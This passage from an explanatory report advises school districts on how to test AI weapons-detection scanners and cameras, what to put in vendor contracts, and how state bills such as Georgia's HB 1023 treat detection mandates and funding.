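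The replicas have to suit the sensor. A realistic plastic pistol is adequate for a camera, but a scanner that detects only metal will miss it. A scanner test needs metal replicas that match real guns in material, size and shape, or disabled guns handled by police officers. The set should include the smallest pistols, since those were the guns Express missed in Columbus. At one pass per minute, 300 passes take five hours.

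For camera systems, the tester should pick locations at random from a floor plan, including places that no camera covers, so that the test also detects gaps in coverage like the one Omnilert blamed at Antioch High School.

The vendor's staff can help install the system but shouldn't know when or where the tests will happen. Both parts of the trial must use the same settings and the same version of the software. This is harder with a product that is still learning. The superintendent of Chartiers Valley, the first district to test Wi-AI, told Reese that he had watched the model get "crisper and more accurate" during its trial. When a model changes like this, early and late results come from different versions. The district should wait until the vendor has finished training, then test a fixed version on new days.

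The board should vote on the pass marks before anyone sees the trial results. Otherwise a district that has already spent months on a product may talk itself into accepting whatever the trial finds. The numbers below are examples.

| Measure | Size of the trial | Pass mark | What a pass shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns carried through a scanner | 93 varied passes | No more than 1 miss | Sensitivity above 95% |
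| Guns shown at random places in the building | 100 tries | At least 59 detected | The cameras detect more than half |
| False camera flags before review | 1,000 camera-days | No more than 4 | Fewer than 1 per 100 camera-days |
| False scanner alarms | Every scan for 20 school days | Fewer than 20 per 1,000 scans | Depends on how much students' results repeat |

A school with 50 cameras can complete 1,000 camera-days in 20 school days, but a trial of this length can't show that false alerts will rarely reach the police. Even if none got past the reviewers during the trial, the true rate could be as high as 3 per 1,000 camera-days, or 27 a year at this school. After buying the system, the district therefore has to keep counting the false alerts that get past reviewers.

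### What to put in the contract

The contract should give the district ownership of its images, flags, reviewers' decisions and activity logs, and the right to export them in a usable form. Without that right, a district may be unable to investigate its own false alarms. The contract should also require the vendor to get the board's permission before training software on students' data. At Hempfield, Wi-AI kept collecting training data on students after they entered the building, although CurvePoint says its system doesn't store information that identifies individuals.

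A confidentiality clause should not stop the district from publishing results. A quarterly report could give the number of scans or camera-days, flags, alerts and dispatches at each school. It should also list the weapons found by type, known misses, and any searches or discipline that followed a false alarm. Camera locations and details of weak points can stay private.

Software updates can suddenly change a system's performance. The district should get 30 days' notice of an update, a plain description of what it changes, and the right to go back to the earlier version. It can then repeat a short staged test before accepting the update. The vendor should also give notice when it changes its recommended settings. When Evolv introduced its setting for detecting more knives, it advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. A district that had budgeted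 for fast walk-through screening would have had to pay for a slower process.

The contract also needs thresholds for suspending the system. Suppose staff carry test guns through a scanner 20 times each month and suspend its use if it misses four or more. A scanner with 95% sensitivity would fail this test by chance less than 2% of the time. One whose sensitivity had dropped to 70% would fail about 89% of the time. For false alarms, the district could suspend the system if the rate stays above the pass mark for two weeks. A single false alert that leads police to point guns at a student should be enough to suspend the system until the district finds the cause.

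A contract should entitle the district to a refund if the product fails a test or the vendor has misdescribed it, and should let the district cancel if the grant that pays for the system ends. Evolv's contracts generally locked schools in for several years, according to the FTC, and regulators may not be able to recover a district's money. Ferguson explains that the Supreme Court has limited the legal provision the FTC used against Evolv to orders about future conduct. The FTC could therefore stop Evolv from collecting further payments from schools that canceled, but could not use that provision to obtain refunds.

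The buyer as well as the seller can be liable for a missed weapon or a false alarm. Ehni Ler Htoo, the student stabbed in Utica, sued Evolv, its contractor, the city and the school district. According to Louisville Public Media, he accuses the district of a "lack of due diligence", saying the board did not research the company adequately or consider alternatives. He also alleges that the companies failed to train the people who ran the scanners.

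A written record of the trial and the vendor's answers would help a district defend itself against such a claim. The contract should list the vendor's performance promises, so that breaking a promise breaches the contract. It should also require the vendor to provide training, carry insurance and cover claims caused by its own errors. A vendor will probably refuse to pay for every attack its product fails to prevent, which is fair because no detector catches everything, but it has less reason to refuse responsibility for describing its product falsely.

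### What states require and pay for

Georgia came close to requiring weapons detection in every public school. In January 2026, Chuck Efstration, a Republican whose district includes Apalachee High School, where a shooting killed four people in 2024, introduced House Bill 1023. The House passed it by 151 votes to 11, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia bills*. The bill would have required detection at every entrance meant for students, except emergency exits and doors with locks and alarms. Schools could have used ordinary metal detectors or handheld wands instead of AI.

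A Senate committee approved an amended version in March, according to Insurance Journal's *Georgia Could Become First State With Weapons Detection in All Public Schools* (2026). The full Senate then tabled it on March 31, and LegiList's *HB 1023* (2026) lists the bill as failed.

Efstration argued that courthouses screen visitors even though screening can't remove every risk, and that schools deserve the same protection. Students from Apalachee testified that detectors had made them feel safe at school again, which is a benefit in itself. But a courthouse can keep trained staff at a few doors all day, and Kenneth Trump, the school safety consultant, told Blad that schools lack the secure areas and constant screening of an airport. He urged states to pause before passing mandates.

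Funding was also a problem. The bill would have covered more than 2,300 schools by July 2027, and each could have used $69,000 a year from existing state safety grants, according to *While Georgia’s HB 1023 Did Not Pass the Senate* by Xtract One, which sells weapons detectors and so has an interest in such laws. At Maryland's average cost of $82,000 per employee, the grant would not pay for one full-time person, and each lane needs at least two. An assistant superintendent in Cobb County told lawmakers that many districts had already committed their grants to contracts with school police.

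Similar bills in South Carolina and Rhode Island had not reached a full vote in either chamber by late March 2026. In 2025, a Tennessee legislator proposed grants for districts to pilot detection systems. Federal money can pay for equipment too, as it did for Hempfield's elementary school detectors.

As Blad describes them, these proposals don't require vendors to prove how many weapons their products find or how often they give false alarms. The statement of purpose in the Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1023* (2026) covers the duty to use detection systems, exceptions, funding and a definition, but not a performance test. The FTC's order requires evidence only from Evolv. A district therefore can't assume that a state grant or mandate means the state has tested the product.

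Pilot grants like those proposed in Tennessee would be a good place for such a requirement. A state could make payment depend on each district reporting the same counts and running the same staged tests. Thirty schools with 1,000 students each could complete 300,000 scans in ten school days, and the results would cover a much wider range of students and buildings than any one district could test.
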